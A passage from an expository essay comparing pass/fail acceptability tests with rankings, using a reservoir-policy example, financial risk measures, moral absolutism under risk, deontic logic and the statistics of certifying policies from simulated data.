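Held offers two repairs. The first stops the charge from growing above 5°C, on the grounds that a cautious decision-maker wouldn't distinguish between catastrophes. With that cap, thinning the tail in his test moved the two-thirds point of warming only from 2°C to 1.95°C. The second uses a distribution that rules out a climate already on the edge of runaway warming. Its tail shrinks as 1/θ³, and the two-thirds point moved to 1.996°C.

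Held prefers the cap because it also works with steeper charges, but it adds another number for somebody to choose. The cap also means that the formula no longer satisfies the axiom above 5°C. If the world learned that it would pass 5°C whatever it did, the formula would again provide no reason to limit the damage.

### How much of the target is damage?

Cost-risk analysis treats a target as a summary of harms that nobody can yet measure well. Some of these harms are becoming easier to measure, but it is still unclear how much of the charge for risk they account for. *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), from FNK, a research unit at the University of Hamburg, describes work by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz that splits the charge into an estimate of damage to agriculture, labour productivity and human health, and a price on the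 remaining risk.

They found that the measured damage explains 58% of the risk implied by a 2°C target with a 65% chance of success. With an updated climate model, the price and the limit led to nearly the same policy, as Held's proof suggests. Uncertainty about the climate sensitivity affected the recommended policy more than uncertainty about the damage did.

The other 42% could reflect harms outside the three categories, such as the loss of species or the collapse of ice sheets, or caution beyond what any list of harms would justify. The calibration can't separate the two, because it sets the total charge at whatever level makes the model meet the target. If governments had agreed on 1.5°C with the same probability, the implied risk would presumably have been larger, and the same damage would have accounted for a smaller share of it, without any change in the science.

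## Ranking policies by the strictest test they pass

A price on risk replaces the limit with a charge. The authority could instead keep its test, add stricter and laxer versions, and rank policies by the strictest version each one passes. In the high jump, similarly, an athlete either clears the bar or doesn't at each height, and whoever clears the highest bar wins.

### Multiplying the limits

Suppose the authority multiplies both reservoir limits by a number t. At t = 1, the limits are the original 1% and 10 days. At t = 0.5 they are 0.5% and 5 days, and at t = 2 they are 2% and 20 days. A policy's score is the smallest t at which it passes, so lower is better.

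| Policy | Flood probability ÷ 1% | Shortage days ÷ 10 | Smallest t |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Policies that pass the original test have a score t of at most 1, and the others score higher, so ranking from lowest t to highest puts passing policies first without a separate rule. If a policy fails, t − 1 is its largest violation, as a fraction of the limit it breaks. If it passes, 1 − t is its smallest margin, also as a fraction of the limit.

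The tests have to be *nested*, meaning that a policy that passes one must also pass every laxer one. Limits of 2% and 5 days are neither stricter nor laxer than limits of 1% and 10 days, so a nested set of tests can't include both pairs.

Revenue does not affect this order. B has less frequent floods and fewer shortage days than A, so it passes every test that A passes, and no family of tests that moves only these two limits can rank A above B. To make revenue count, the authority could add a minimum revenue that rises as the other limits tighten. Wierzbicki's achievement functions rank policies in this way, apart from their small correction term.

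### Adding to the limits

The authority could also loosen the test by adding 2 days to the shortage limit for each percentage point it adds to the flood probability limit. The limits are then 1 + m percent and 10 + 2m days, and m = 0 gives the original test.

C needs m = 0.5 to cover its flood risk. E needs only 0.2 for floods but 1.0 for shortages, because it exceeds the shortage limit by 2 days. C therefore ranks above E, whereas multiplication put E above C. The full order is B (−0.8), A (−0.2), C (0.5), E (1.0), D (10), where a negative number means the policy would still pass if the limits were tighter.

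The exchange rate causes the reversal. Multiplying the limits by t adds t − 1 percentage points to one and 10(t − 1) days to the other, which is the same as adding to both limits at a rate of 10 days per percentage point. E ranks above C at any rate above 4. D ranks above C at rates above 40, and above E at rates above 100.

The original test belongs to all these families, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Each of the twelve strict orders that put A and B above C, D and E comes from a nested family in which the strictest test accepts only the first policy in the order, the next accepts the first two, and so on. Choosing a family therefore amounts to choosing a ranking and requires the same extra information.

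It may still be an easier way to supply that information. An authority might already have written limits for droughts (1.2% and 30 days) and for emergencies (2% and 40 days). A and B pass the ordinary limits, D and E fail those but pass the drought limits, and C passes only the emergency limits. This gives a ranking with ties, based on the authority's own decisions. But the drought limits presumably allow 30 shortage days because water is scarce in a drought, so the authority might not consider D as good as E in an ordinary year.

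In *Characterization of BSDE-induced dynamic risk measures via acceptance sets*, Ferrari, Laeven and colleagues (2026) trace the use of such families to the economist Menahem Yaari. (BSDEs are backward stochastic differential equations, which start from a final value and work back.) In 1965 Yaari considered the set of gambles a person accepts at each level of wealth, and pointed out that one could in principle observe this set without any prior theory of the person's preferences.

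### Capital requirements

The best-known families of this kind come from finance, where the adjustment is an amount of money. In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath started from an *acceptance set*, which contains the financial positions that a regulator would accept. A position X is a list of what a portfolio will be worth in each possible future state. If K is the acceptance set, the risk of X is the least capital that makes it acceptable:

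ρ(X) = inf { m : X + m ∈ K }.

Here inf means the smallest such m or, if there is no smallest one, the value that the sufficient amounts approach. If ρ(X) is negative, its absolute value is the amount of money the firm could withdraw and still pass.

*Risk Measures and Efficient Use of Capital* (Artzner, Delbaen and Koch-Medina, 2009) gives an example with three states and a very strict test. To pass, a position must not lose money in any state. The paper's position X is worth −16, 1 or −7. Suppose a second position, Y, is worth 0, 0 or −12. If the firm adds cash in its home currency at zero interest, X needs 16 to pass and Y needs 12, so Y is less risky.

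The firm could instead put the capital into a foreign currency that costs 1 per unit today and will be worth 2, 1 or 0.5 in the three states. X then needs 14 units to have the necessary 7 in the third state. Y needs 24, because it loses money exactly when the currency is weak.

| What the firm may add | Capital for X | Capital for Y | Less risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home currency | 16 | 12 | Y |
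| Foreign currency | 14 | 24 | X |
| Any combination of the two | 10 | 8 | Y |

In the last row, the firm covers X with 4 units of home currency and 6 of foreign currency. For Y, it borrows 8 units of foreign currency and holds 16 of home currency, at a net cost of 8.

The regulator's test is the same in all three rows. Artzner and colleagues point out that an acceptance set implies no preferences beyond dividing positions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and that the firm's risk manager chooses which asset to add. They also prove that no asset is the cheapest choice for every position if the acceptance set meets their standard conditions and borrowing one asset to hold another is never acceptable without further capital. So the rule "use the cheapest asset" doesn't give a single asset for ranking all positions.

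Drapeau and Kupper (2012), in *Risk Preferences and their Robust Representation*, describe a cautious alternative for banks that operate in several currencies. The regulator still has to choose a list of currencies, and the required amount must be enough whichever of them the bank puts it in. With the two currencies above, X needs 16 and Y needs 24.

A capital requirement has a clear meaning because a firm can add money. The same would be true at the reservoir if the operator could pay to reduce flood risk and shortages. Suppose each unit of money spent on dredging the lake removes both 0.1 percentage points of flood probability and one shortage day. C then needs 5 units, E needs 2 and D needs 20. If the operator can't dredge, but can buy pumps that remove 0.1 percentage points of flood probability per unit and trucked water that removes half a shortage day per unit, C needs 5, E needs 6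 and D needs 40, so C and E change places again.

With the pumps, C would pass and still earn 125, more than A earns. The operator would then have a new passing policy and might no longer need to rank the failing ones. If no such repair exists, no one could pay the 5 units, and they are a poor measure of how bad C is.

### The correspondence between rankings and families

Drapeau and Kupper explain when a ranking and a family of tests contain the same information. They start with a *risk order*, a ranking of positions by risk in which a position that is certain to be better is never riskier, and a blend of two positions is never riskier than the riskier of the two.

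On the other side is a *risk acceptance family*, which has an acceptance set K_m for each risk level m. The family must be:

- increasing: if m ≤ n, then K_m lies inside K_n;
- convex: any weighted average of two positions in K_m is also in K_m;
- monotone: anything better for sure than a position in K_m is also in K_m;
- right-continuous: K_m contains exactly the positions that belong to K_n for every n > m.

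Two formulas convert a numerical risk measure ρ into a family and back:

K_m = { x : ρ(x) ≤ m } and ρ(x) = inf { m : x ∈ K_m }.

Nothing gets lost in either direction. A risk order, in turn, fixes ρ up to a change of scale that preserves the order.

Right-continuity matters when a policy must stay strictly below a limit. If the flood probability had to be less than t percent, C would pass at every t above 1.5 but not at 1.5, so there would be no strictest test that it passes. The formula would still give C a score of 1.5, but converting the scores back into tests would produce limits of "at most t percent" instead of "less than t percent".

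The correspondence also requires a ranking that numbers can represent, and strict priority isn't one when scores vary continuously. Suppose flood risk comes first and revenue breaks ties. Each flood probability would need its own stretch of the number line, running from the number for the lowest revenue to the number for the highest. The number line can't hold as many non-overlapping stretches as there are probabilities. So no family indexed by a single number reproduces strict priority, although one always exists for a finite list of policies.

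Drapeau and Kupper also derive two families from a single test in finance. A position passes the test if the average of l(loss) is at most c, where the function l gives extra weight to large losses. The additive family measures how much cash must be added to the position for it to pass. The multiplicative family measures the number by which the firm must divide the position for it to pass, which generalises an index of riskiness proposed by Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano.

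For example, let a position pass if the average of e^loss is at most e, or about 2.72. The average is 7.4 for a certain loss of 2 and 15.7 for a 10% chance of losing 5, so both fail. To make them pass, the firm must add 1.00 in cash to the certain loss and 1.76 to the gamble, so the gamble is riskier by this measure. The ranking reverses if the firm shrinks the positions instead, because it must divide the certain loss by 2.00 but the gamble by only 1.72. Shrinking helps the gamble more because e^loss falls steeply when a large loss gets smaller.

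### Mixing and diversifying

If every test in a family is convex, the ranking has a preference for diversification, because a blend of two positions passes every test that both of them pass. The blend therefore never ranks below the worse of the two.

Limits on expected totals have this property for mixes. A mix can even rank above both policies in it. For example, running D with probability 2/9 and C otherwise gives a flood probability of 1.37% and 13.7 shortage days. The strictest test this mix passes is t = 1.37, compared with t = 1.5 for C and t = 3.0 for D.

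However, choosing between policies at random is different from blending their actions. Drapeau and Kupper describe a lender choosing between two independent loans, each with a 1% chance of default, who cares only about the probability of losing money. If the lender tosses a coin to choose a loan, the probability stays at 1%. If the lender puts half the money into each, it rises to 1.99%, although the likely loss is half as large. Similarly, limits on expected totals imply nothing about a reservoir operator who sets the gates halfway between C's setting and D's.

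Value at Risk, a standard measure in banking, is the least capital that keeps the probability of a loss at or below a chosen level. Its tests therefore have the same defect as the lender's. *Star-shaped acceptability indexes* (2021) accommodates Value at Risk by replacing the diversification condition with a weaker one, that shrinking a position never makes it less acceptable.

Some researchers give up convexity to describe how people behave. *A Satisficing Alternative to Prospect Theory* (Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, 2009) models people who avoid or seek risk depending on where a payoff lies relative to a target. Someone below the target may prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a blend that is sure to fall short.

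### Acceptability indices and satisficing measures

In *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, Cherny and Madan (2009) rank trades by how much stress they can withstand. Higher stress levels give more weight to bad outcomes, so fewer trades keep a non-negative expected value. A trade's *acceptability index* is the highest stress level at which its expected value is still non-negative.

One of their indices replaces a single outcome with the worst of several independent draws. Suppose a trade gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. The expected value of the worst of n draws is

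10 × 0.9ⁿ − 20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which is 1.87 for three draws and −0.32 for four. Another trade gains only 2 but does so with probability 0.99, and it also loses 20 otherwise. It stays positive for up to nine draws, so it ranks higher, even though its ordinary expected value is 1.78 and the first trade's is 7.

The index has to satisfy four axioms. A trade that does better in every outcome never scores lower, two trades that reach a level also reach it when combined, changing the size of a trade leaves its index unchanged, and a technical continuity condition holds. *Acceptability maximization* (2020) restates the theorem that an index with no upper bound satisfies these axioms exactly when it is the highest level x at which ρₓ(X) ≤ 0, for some family of *coherent* risk measures ρₓ that increases with x. Under a coherent measure, combining trades never requires more capital than holding them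 separately, and doubling a trade doubles the capital it needs. Doubling leaves the index unchanged, so ranking trades by index can give a different order from ranking them by required capital.

*Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* (Brown and Sim, 2009) describes *satisficing measures*, which rank positions by how dependably they reach a target, such as a fixed return or a competitor's result. Brown and Sim argue that investors usually find a target easier to state than a tolerance for risk. The probability of reaching the target is a simple measure of this kind, but it can penalise diversification. If the lender's target is to avoid a loss, splitting one loan into two half-loans lowers the probability of success from 99% to 98%.

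Brown and Sim therefore propose a class of measures that reward diversification. Tests on averages can at least remove the penalty for it. Suppose each loan earns 5 or loses 100, and the lender looks for the smallest share of the worst outcomes that breaks even on average. That share is 21% whether the lender makes a single loan or splits the money equally between two, so the lender has no reason to avoid splitting it.

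In *Ranking Metrics*, Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2026) weaken the diversification condition further, requiring only that a blend of a risky position and a certain payoff never ranks below both. They prove that any ranking metric that satisfies this condition and monotonicity comes from a nested family of tests, and that every nested family of suitable tests gives such a metric.

One example is the h-index, which scores researchers by their citations. The test at level h requires at least h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose three papers have 9, 9 and 2 citations reaches level 2, while one with 3, 3 and 3 reaches level 3. A variant requires at least h papers with at least h² citations each, which is the same test at level 1. Under the variant, the first researcher still reaches level 2, but the second reaches only level 1.

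Hitaj and colleagues also ranked 15 portfolios of 27 American shares each by their performance in 2023. Ranking them by return relative to the average loss on the worst days put three portfolios that had gained between 21% and 24% on top. Ranking them by a measure based on the best days put three others on top, including the two with the lowest average returns, −22% and −20%. An investor would need to know which kind of test the ranking used before relying on it.

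### Tests at several dates

Applying a family of tests at more than one date is harder. A capital requirement is *time-consistent* if a firm gets the same answer whether it calculates the requirement in one step or two. In two steps, the firm first calculates how much capital it would need at a later date under each course of events, and then how much it needs today to cover that obligation. Ferrari and colleagues translate this into the condition on the tests that a position passes at a given level today exactly when the obligation to provide its later capital passes at that level today.

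Value at Risk doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a firm has a 0.05% chance of losing 100 and must keep the probability of a loss larger than its capital at or below 1%. Calculated in one step, it needs no capital. But suppose there is a 2% chance of bad news in June, which would raise the probability of the loss to 2.5%. The firm would then need 100 in June. The chance of needing that capital is 2%, which exceeds the 1% limit, so when the requirement is calculated in two steps, the firm needs 100 now.

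With more dates, we can repeat this argument for even less likely losses. Ferrari and colleagues study a model in which information arrives continuously and added cash reduces the requirement one for one. They prove that only one time-consistent requirement never falls below Value at Risk and is zero when a firm holds nothing. It is the worst-case requirement, under which the firm must hold enough capital to cover its largest possible loss, however unlikely.

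## Absolute prohibitions, risk and repeated acts

A firm that had to cover its largest possible loss, however unlikely, could do very little business. Absolute moral prohibitions raise a similar difficulty. A moral absolutist holds that some kinds of act are wrong whatever their benefits. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Immanuel Kant on breaking promises and Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent as examples.

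Such a prohibition is an acceptability test, because it judges an act without comparing it with the alternatives. But people often know only the probability p that an act is of the prohibited kind. Huemer considers three rules for that case:

- The act is wrong whenever p is above zero. Almost anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten making, so nearly every act would be wrong.
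- The act is wrong only when p is 1. Almost nothing is that certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
- The act is wrong whenever p is above some threshold t. Below t, good enough consequences can justify the risk.

The third rule is the natural choice, but it requires a specific probability threshold. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why an act should be perfectly all right if it has a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly wrong if the chance is 28%.

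Tarsney's own answer starts from an example in which you have tickets to a big game this afternoon but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better, and breaking one worse, than anything that merely affects your enjoyment. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, both options have a 50% chance of a result worth at least 20. But painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that, and only painting can turn out to keep a promise. Painting is therefore at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of result, and more likely to reach some. This relation is called *stochastic dominance*, and Tarsney argues that nobody should choose a dominated option.

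At 49%, the game is more likely than painting to give a result worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore 50%. The threshold falls to 40% if there is also a one-in-three chance that your team loses and you have a miserable afternoon.

This argument supports a specific threshold, but a very lax one. Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't feel free to pass a sentence with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He treats the result as a minimum requirement, to which an absolutist can add stricter rules for graver wrongs.

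### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises an objection that applies even to a well-chosen threshold. Two skiers are going down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The moral theory in the example requires you to kill a deliberate attacker to save others, but absolutely prohibits killing someone who endangers others innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

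Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Shooting the first skier carries a 4% risk of killing an innocent person, which is below the threshold, so you ought to shoot. The same is true of the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%,

which is above the threshold. So you ought to shoot the first, you ought to shoot the second, and you must not shoot both.

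Two acts can each be right while doing both is wrong, if each is right only when the other is not done. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. His principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong" therefore covers only acts that are each right whether or not the person also does the other. The skiers meet this condition, because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent or on what happens to the other's potential victims, so the threshold rule violates even this restricted principle.

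### Acts, years and whole policies

The reservoir limit has the same problem with time. Policy A has an annual flood probability of 0.8%. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in fifty years is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. The table applies a 1% flood limit to three periods, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the months.

| Period | A | B | C | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
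| One month | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.13% | A, B and C |
| One year | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% | A and B |
| Fifty years | 33% | 9.5% | 53% | none |

The authority could adjust the limit to the length of the period. A risk of 1% a year amounts to 39.5% over fifty years, so for policies with a constant annual risk, a fifty-year limit of 39.5% is equivalent to an annual limit of 1%. If the risk varies from year to year, a policy can meet the fifty-year limit and still break the annual one. An operator who ran C in five of the fifty years and B in the rest would have a 15.3% chance of at least one flood, well within the fifty-year limit, but would break the annual limit five times.

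Moral thresholds don't even have a standard period to convert from. Huemer considers a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold t. If t is 5%, at most one in 20,000 people convicted would be innocent on average, which is extremely cautious. Yet if every conviction carried that much risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would exceed 5% by the 1,026th conviction. Applying the threshold to the whole series of convictions would therefore rule out almost any criminal justice system for a large society.

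Counting only the risks that a particular person has taken would make a defendant's fate depend on the jurors' earlier service. Huemer points out that a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99% certainty in the next trial, while a new juror would need only 95%.

### Counting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that a threshold avoids the objection if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 4% risk of dying innocently, which is below the threshold. The 7.84% is the risk that at least one of them dies innocently, and no individual bears that risk, so on this view it is permissible to shoot both.

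This reply handles the skiers and, in large part, the courts, where the chance of punishing some innocent person is close to 100% but each individual's risk is small. It doesn't help when the same person bears several risks. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a drug that might harm her. If each drug carries an independent 4% risk, each treatment is permissible on its own, but the three together carry an 11.5% risk. Nor does the reply solve the fifty-year problem, because a family that stays on the shore for fifty years bears the whole 33% risk.

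A rule that considers only each person's risk can also permit appalling acts. In Huemer's example, the threshold is 10% and a soldier has several ways to end a war. One is to shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Another is to have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10%, so the rule permits destroying a city but not shooting the brother. Similarly, a 5% threshold would permit killing one of 21 people chosen by lot.

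Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes changing the idea of risk instead of the idea of rights. He distinguishes risk that depends on probability from risk that depends on how abnormal circumstances would have to be for harm to occur. In the second sense, doing two acts is only as risky as doing the riskier one alone, so risks don't build up. To apply this to the reservoir, however, someone would have to decide whether a winter of heavy snow is abnormal when one comes about every ten years.

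### Judging each choice separately

Tarsney replies that moral assessment applies to one choice at a time. An absolutist won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later, so there is no reason to add up the risks of separate choices. On this view, if each shot is right, then taking both is right, and the combined risk of 7.84% is irrelevant.

Jackson and Smith anticipated something like this and imagined a case in which you could hit both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney answers that you still make two choices and carry them out with one movement, because you could have shot either skier alone. But if the only possible shot hits both, you make just one choice, and its risk is above the threshold. So you may kill both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is "extremely counterintuitive".

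Tarsney accepts it because the alternatives seem worse. Suppose it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others for certain. Then a thousand people may each do so, with different potential victims. It is hard to see why one person should not be allowed to do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing one button with the same effect. The chance that someone innocent dies is then about 99.996%, and the expected number of deaths is ten. If the risks were linked so that exactly ten innocent people were sure to die, and the agent even knew their names, the act would seem no worse. But then it is permissible to kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand, and absolutism is false. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney would reject the step from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

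### Giving up the priority, or putting a ceiling on its rival

Huemer instead recommends giving prohibitions a finite weight. If a certain violation counts for W, a violation with probability p counts for pW. Two shots with a 4% risk each then count for 0.08W, whether one judges them separately or together, and there is no threshold for the total to cross. But anyone who thinks that saving ten lives outweighs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person must then hold that W is worth less than a thousand lives. It would therefore be right to kill one innocent person to save a thousand others, which is the conclusion Tarsney's absolutist was trying to avoid.

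Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, try to keep a strict priority among values without departing from expected utility theory. Their example is the view that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. Lee-Stronach's thesis explains how this can work with finite numbers. Each further headache prevented adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling c but never reaches it. If the value of a life, v, is at least c, saving a life for certain is better than preventing any number of headaches.

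A chance p of saving a life of value v is worth pv. If pv is at least the ceiling c, the chance outweighs any number of headaches; otherwise, enough headaches outweigh it. The threshold probability is therefore c/v. If the ceiling is a thousandth of the value of a life, any chance above 0.1% of saving someone takes priority. The change at the threshold is not abrupt, because just below it the number of headaches needed to outweigh the chance is finite but enormous, and the ranking satisfies the continuity axiom.

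Repeated acts are still a problem. In one of Lee-Stronach's examples, a life is worth 10, and a donor can use $1,000 to cure ten thousand headaches, worth about 5, or to buy a 1% chance of saving a life, worth 0.1. The donor cures the headaches and then receives another $1,000 to give. If the count of cured headaches starts again, curing ten thousand more is worth about 5, and the donor should do so. But it is worth only about 0.001 if the count continues from the first gift, so the donor should try to save a life instead.

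Neither way of counting is satisfactory in general. If the count restarts with every gift, the donor does more good by paying the same $1,000 in instalments. If it never restarts, headaches the donor cured decades ago make today's gift less valuable. Lee-Stronach discusses Lazar's compromise, which counts earlier gifts only if they went to the same people. This principle is sensible for donations, but it has to come from a view about fairness, because expected utility theory doesn't determine which acts to count together.

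### When every option is wrong

Patrick Hawley suggested in 2008 that absolutists should first eliminate every option whose risk is above the threshold and then choose among the rest by some other rule, such as expected utility. In the skier example, this eliminates shooting both, and you shoot one.

Lee-Stronach replies with a case in which the rule eliminates every option. A doctor must treat thirty patients with drug A or drug B. Each patient has a 90% chance of being someone whom A cures and B harms, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The doctor must not harm any patient, which rules out plans with more than a 95% chance of harming at least one, a very lenient threshold. The doctor also must not give a patient the drug more likely to harm them. Giving everyone A has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of harming at least one patient, which exceeds the threshold. Every other plan gives at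 least one patient the worse drug, so the rule eliminates all the plans, though the doctor should obviously give everyone A.

Lee-Stronach traces the difficulty to the structure of the prohibition. Under what he calls *Option Absolutism*, whether an act has the prohibited property depends on the act alone. He proves that no such rule can meet four modest conditions together: classifying every act as permissible or not, counting some merely risky acts as wrong, counting others as permissible, and respecting a dominance principle. Under *Relational Absolutism*, the property can depend on the alternatives. For example, an act might be wrong because another available act has a lower expected number of violations, and on that rule giving everyone A is permissible.

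The first kind of absolutism is an acceptability test, and the second needs a ranking. Lee-Stronach believes that few, if any, existing moral theories are of the first kind. But Jackson and Smith had a good reason to define absolutism as independent of the alternatives, because otherwise even utilitarianism would be absolutist. It absolutely prohibits any act that produces less utility than another available act. Someone who thinks that killing the innocent is wrong whatever the alternatives would not be satisfied with a rule that only forbids killing more of them than necessary.

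### Duties after a wrong

A person who will break one duty, or has already broken it, may acquire others. Logicians call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard they are to express, using four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
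4. He doesn't go.

The statements contradict each other in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, although they look consistent and none seems to follow from the others. This logic treats a duty as something that happens in every ideal situation. The first statement therefore means that Jones goes in every ideal situation, and the second implies that he also tells his neighbours in each one, so he ought to tell them. But the third and fourth statements together imply that he ought not to, and the logic doesn't allow contradictory duties.

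One could read the third statement as "in every ideal situation, if Jones doesn't go, he doesn't tell them". This removes the contradiction but makes the statement trivially true. Jones goes in every ideal situation, so "if he doesn't go, he does tell them" would be just as true in all of them. A set of ideal situations contains no information about what to do outside it, just as the reservoir limits contain none about C, D and E.

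Bengt Hansson's solution, published in 1969, replaces the set with a ranking of situations. B is obligatory given A if B holds in all the best situations in which A holds. Suppose that going and telling them he is coming is best, and that staying at home without telling them is better than staying at home after telling them. Jones then has two duties that don't contradict each other. He ought to go, because he goes in the best situation of all. Given that he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, because he doesn't tell them in the best of the remaining situations.

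Chisholm's statements leave open whether turning up unannounced ranks second, third or last. The second-best situation also doesn't have to resemble the best one. In the ideal case, Jones tells his neighbours he is coming and then goes. If he stays at home, telling them he is coming meets one of these two requirements, while not telling them meets neither. A rule that counted the requirements met, as MaxSat does, would therefore recommend that he mislead them.

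In the reservoir example, the duty "given that the operator runs C, D or E, it ought to be E" means that E is the best of the failing policies. A further duty for the case where only C and D remain would complete the ranking of the three. Hansson's logic shows how to derive such duties from a ranking, but the authority still has to supply it.

### Building a ranking from verdicts

Some philosophers construct a ranking to fit the verdicts of an existing theory. The simplest form of consequentialism ranks the outcomes of the available acts and permits an act only if its outcome is at least as good as every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to *consequentialise* a different theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that, combined with this rule, yields the same or nearly the same verdicts as that theory. For a ban on lying, the ranking could put every outcome in which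 the agent doesn't lie above every outcome in which the agent does. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any plausible theory can be consequentialised.

Suppose a theory permits policies A and B and prohibits C, D and E. A ranking that reproduces these verdicts must tie A and B for first place, even if the theory's supporters think B is more admirable. C, D and E can follow in any order. Every such ranking agrees with the theory about what is permissible when all five policies are available, so that agreement is no evidence about which prohibited policy is worst.

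Verdicts about shorter lists of options would narrow the choice of ranking. If the theory permitted only E when A and B were unavailable, E would have to rank third. But an Option Absolutist says that C, D and E are all wrong even then. No ranking can reproduce that verdict, because at least one option on a finite list always ranks top. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that theories with such dilemmas can't be consequentialised.

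The method also ranks every permissible option above every wrong one, which isn't always plausible. In Joe Horton's 2017 example, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both, and either rescue will crush your arms. The sacrifice is so great that doing nothing seems permissible. Saving both is permissible too, but saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other without further injury. Any rule that reproduces these verdicts and ranks all passing options above all failing ones must put saving one child below saving neither, even though a child would live and only you would be worse off.

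## Testing and comparing policies from limited data

So far the operator has known each policy's exact flood probability. In practice, someone has to estimate it, usually by simulating the policy over many years of artificial weather and counting the years with a flood, so the estimate depends partly on chance.

Certifying a policy means showing from the available data that it meets a limit. How much data this takes depends on how far the policy is from the limit, while the amount needed to rank two policies depends on how far apart they are, so either task can be much harder than the other.

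### How many years it takes

Suppose a policy's true flood probability is p. An estimate from n independent years has a standard error, or typical error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). A common rule certifies the policy if its estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit, which would happen only about 5% of the time if p were exactly at the limit. If p is a distance d below the limit, the margin shrinks to d when

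n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / d².

For A, p is 0.8% and d is 0.2 percentage points, so n is about 5,400 years.

To rank A and C on flood risk, the operator compares the two estimates with each other. Both vary by luck, so their variances add up, and the gap g between the policies replaces d:

n = 1.645² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / g².

Here q is C's flood probability of 1.5% and g is 0.7 percentage points, so the comparison needs about 1,250 years of data for each policy. The operator can therefore learn that A floods less often than C well before learning that A passes. Fewer than 1,000 years each would usually be enough to certify B and a variant of B with a flood probability of 0.21%, but ranking them would take about 1.1 million years each. In both formulas, halving the distance quadruples the data needed.

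These figures give only about an even chance of success, because half of all estimates are worse than the true value. For a 95% chance of certifying A, the operator would need roughly four times as many years, or more than 21,000.

Simulating both policies with the same weather reduces the number of simulated years needed to rank them. Suppose C floods in every year that A does, and in some others. The comparison then depends only on the years when C floods and A doesn't, and about 380 years of shared weather are enough. Sharing weather doesn't help to certify A, because the limit is a fixed number and doesn't vary with the weather, so it can't cancel the variation in A's results. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues, 2026) notes that analysts generally advise against this technique for checking limits, although it helps in selecting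 the best option.

The normal approximation behind these formulas is poor when floods are very rare. For B, the first formula gives 84 years, but a policy with a 1% flood probability has a 43% chance of going that long without a flood. An exact calculation is easy if no floods occur. A policy with a flood probability of 1% or more has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of going n years without a flood, and this bound first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 flood-free years rule out a flood probability of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

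Policy B has a 55% chance of going 299 years without a flood, and policy A has a 9% chance. A flood during the test is therefore weak evidence that a policy breaks the limit.

*SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies automatically, gives the same kind of guarantee but also covers reward. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that the policy violates a safety constraint or earns less than a declared minimum is at most ε. The 299-year test corresponds to ε = 1% and δ = 5%, with no minimum reward requirement.

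### Luck among many candidates

Suppose the operator tries 50 gate rules that all have flood probabilities just above 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 years without a flood, so two or three will probably seem to pass, and the chance that at least one does is 92%. If the operator then picks a rule because it had no floods, the choice is based on luck.

The same thing happens when policies are ranked by estimated revenue. The highest of many estimates is likely to be too high, because a policy is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its estimate.

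*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) gives a general bound. If each candidate has probability δ of passing by mistake, the chance of returning an unacceptable one can be as high as δ times the number of candidates, with a maximum of 1.

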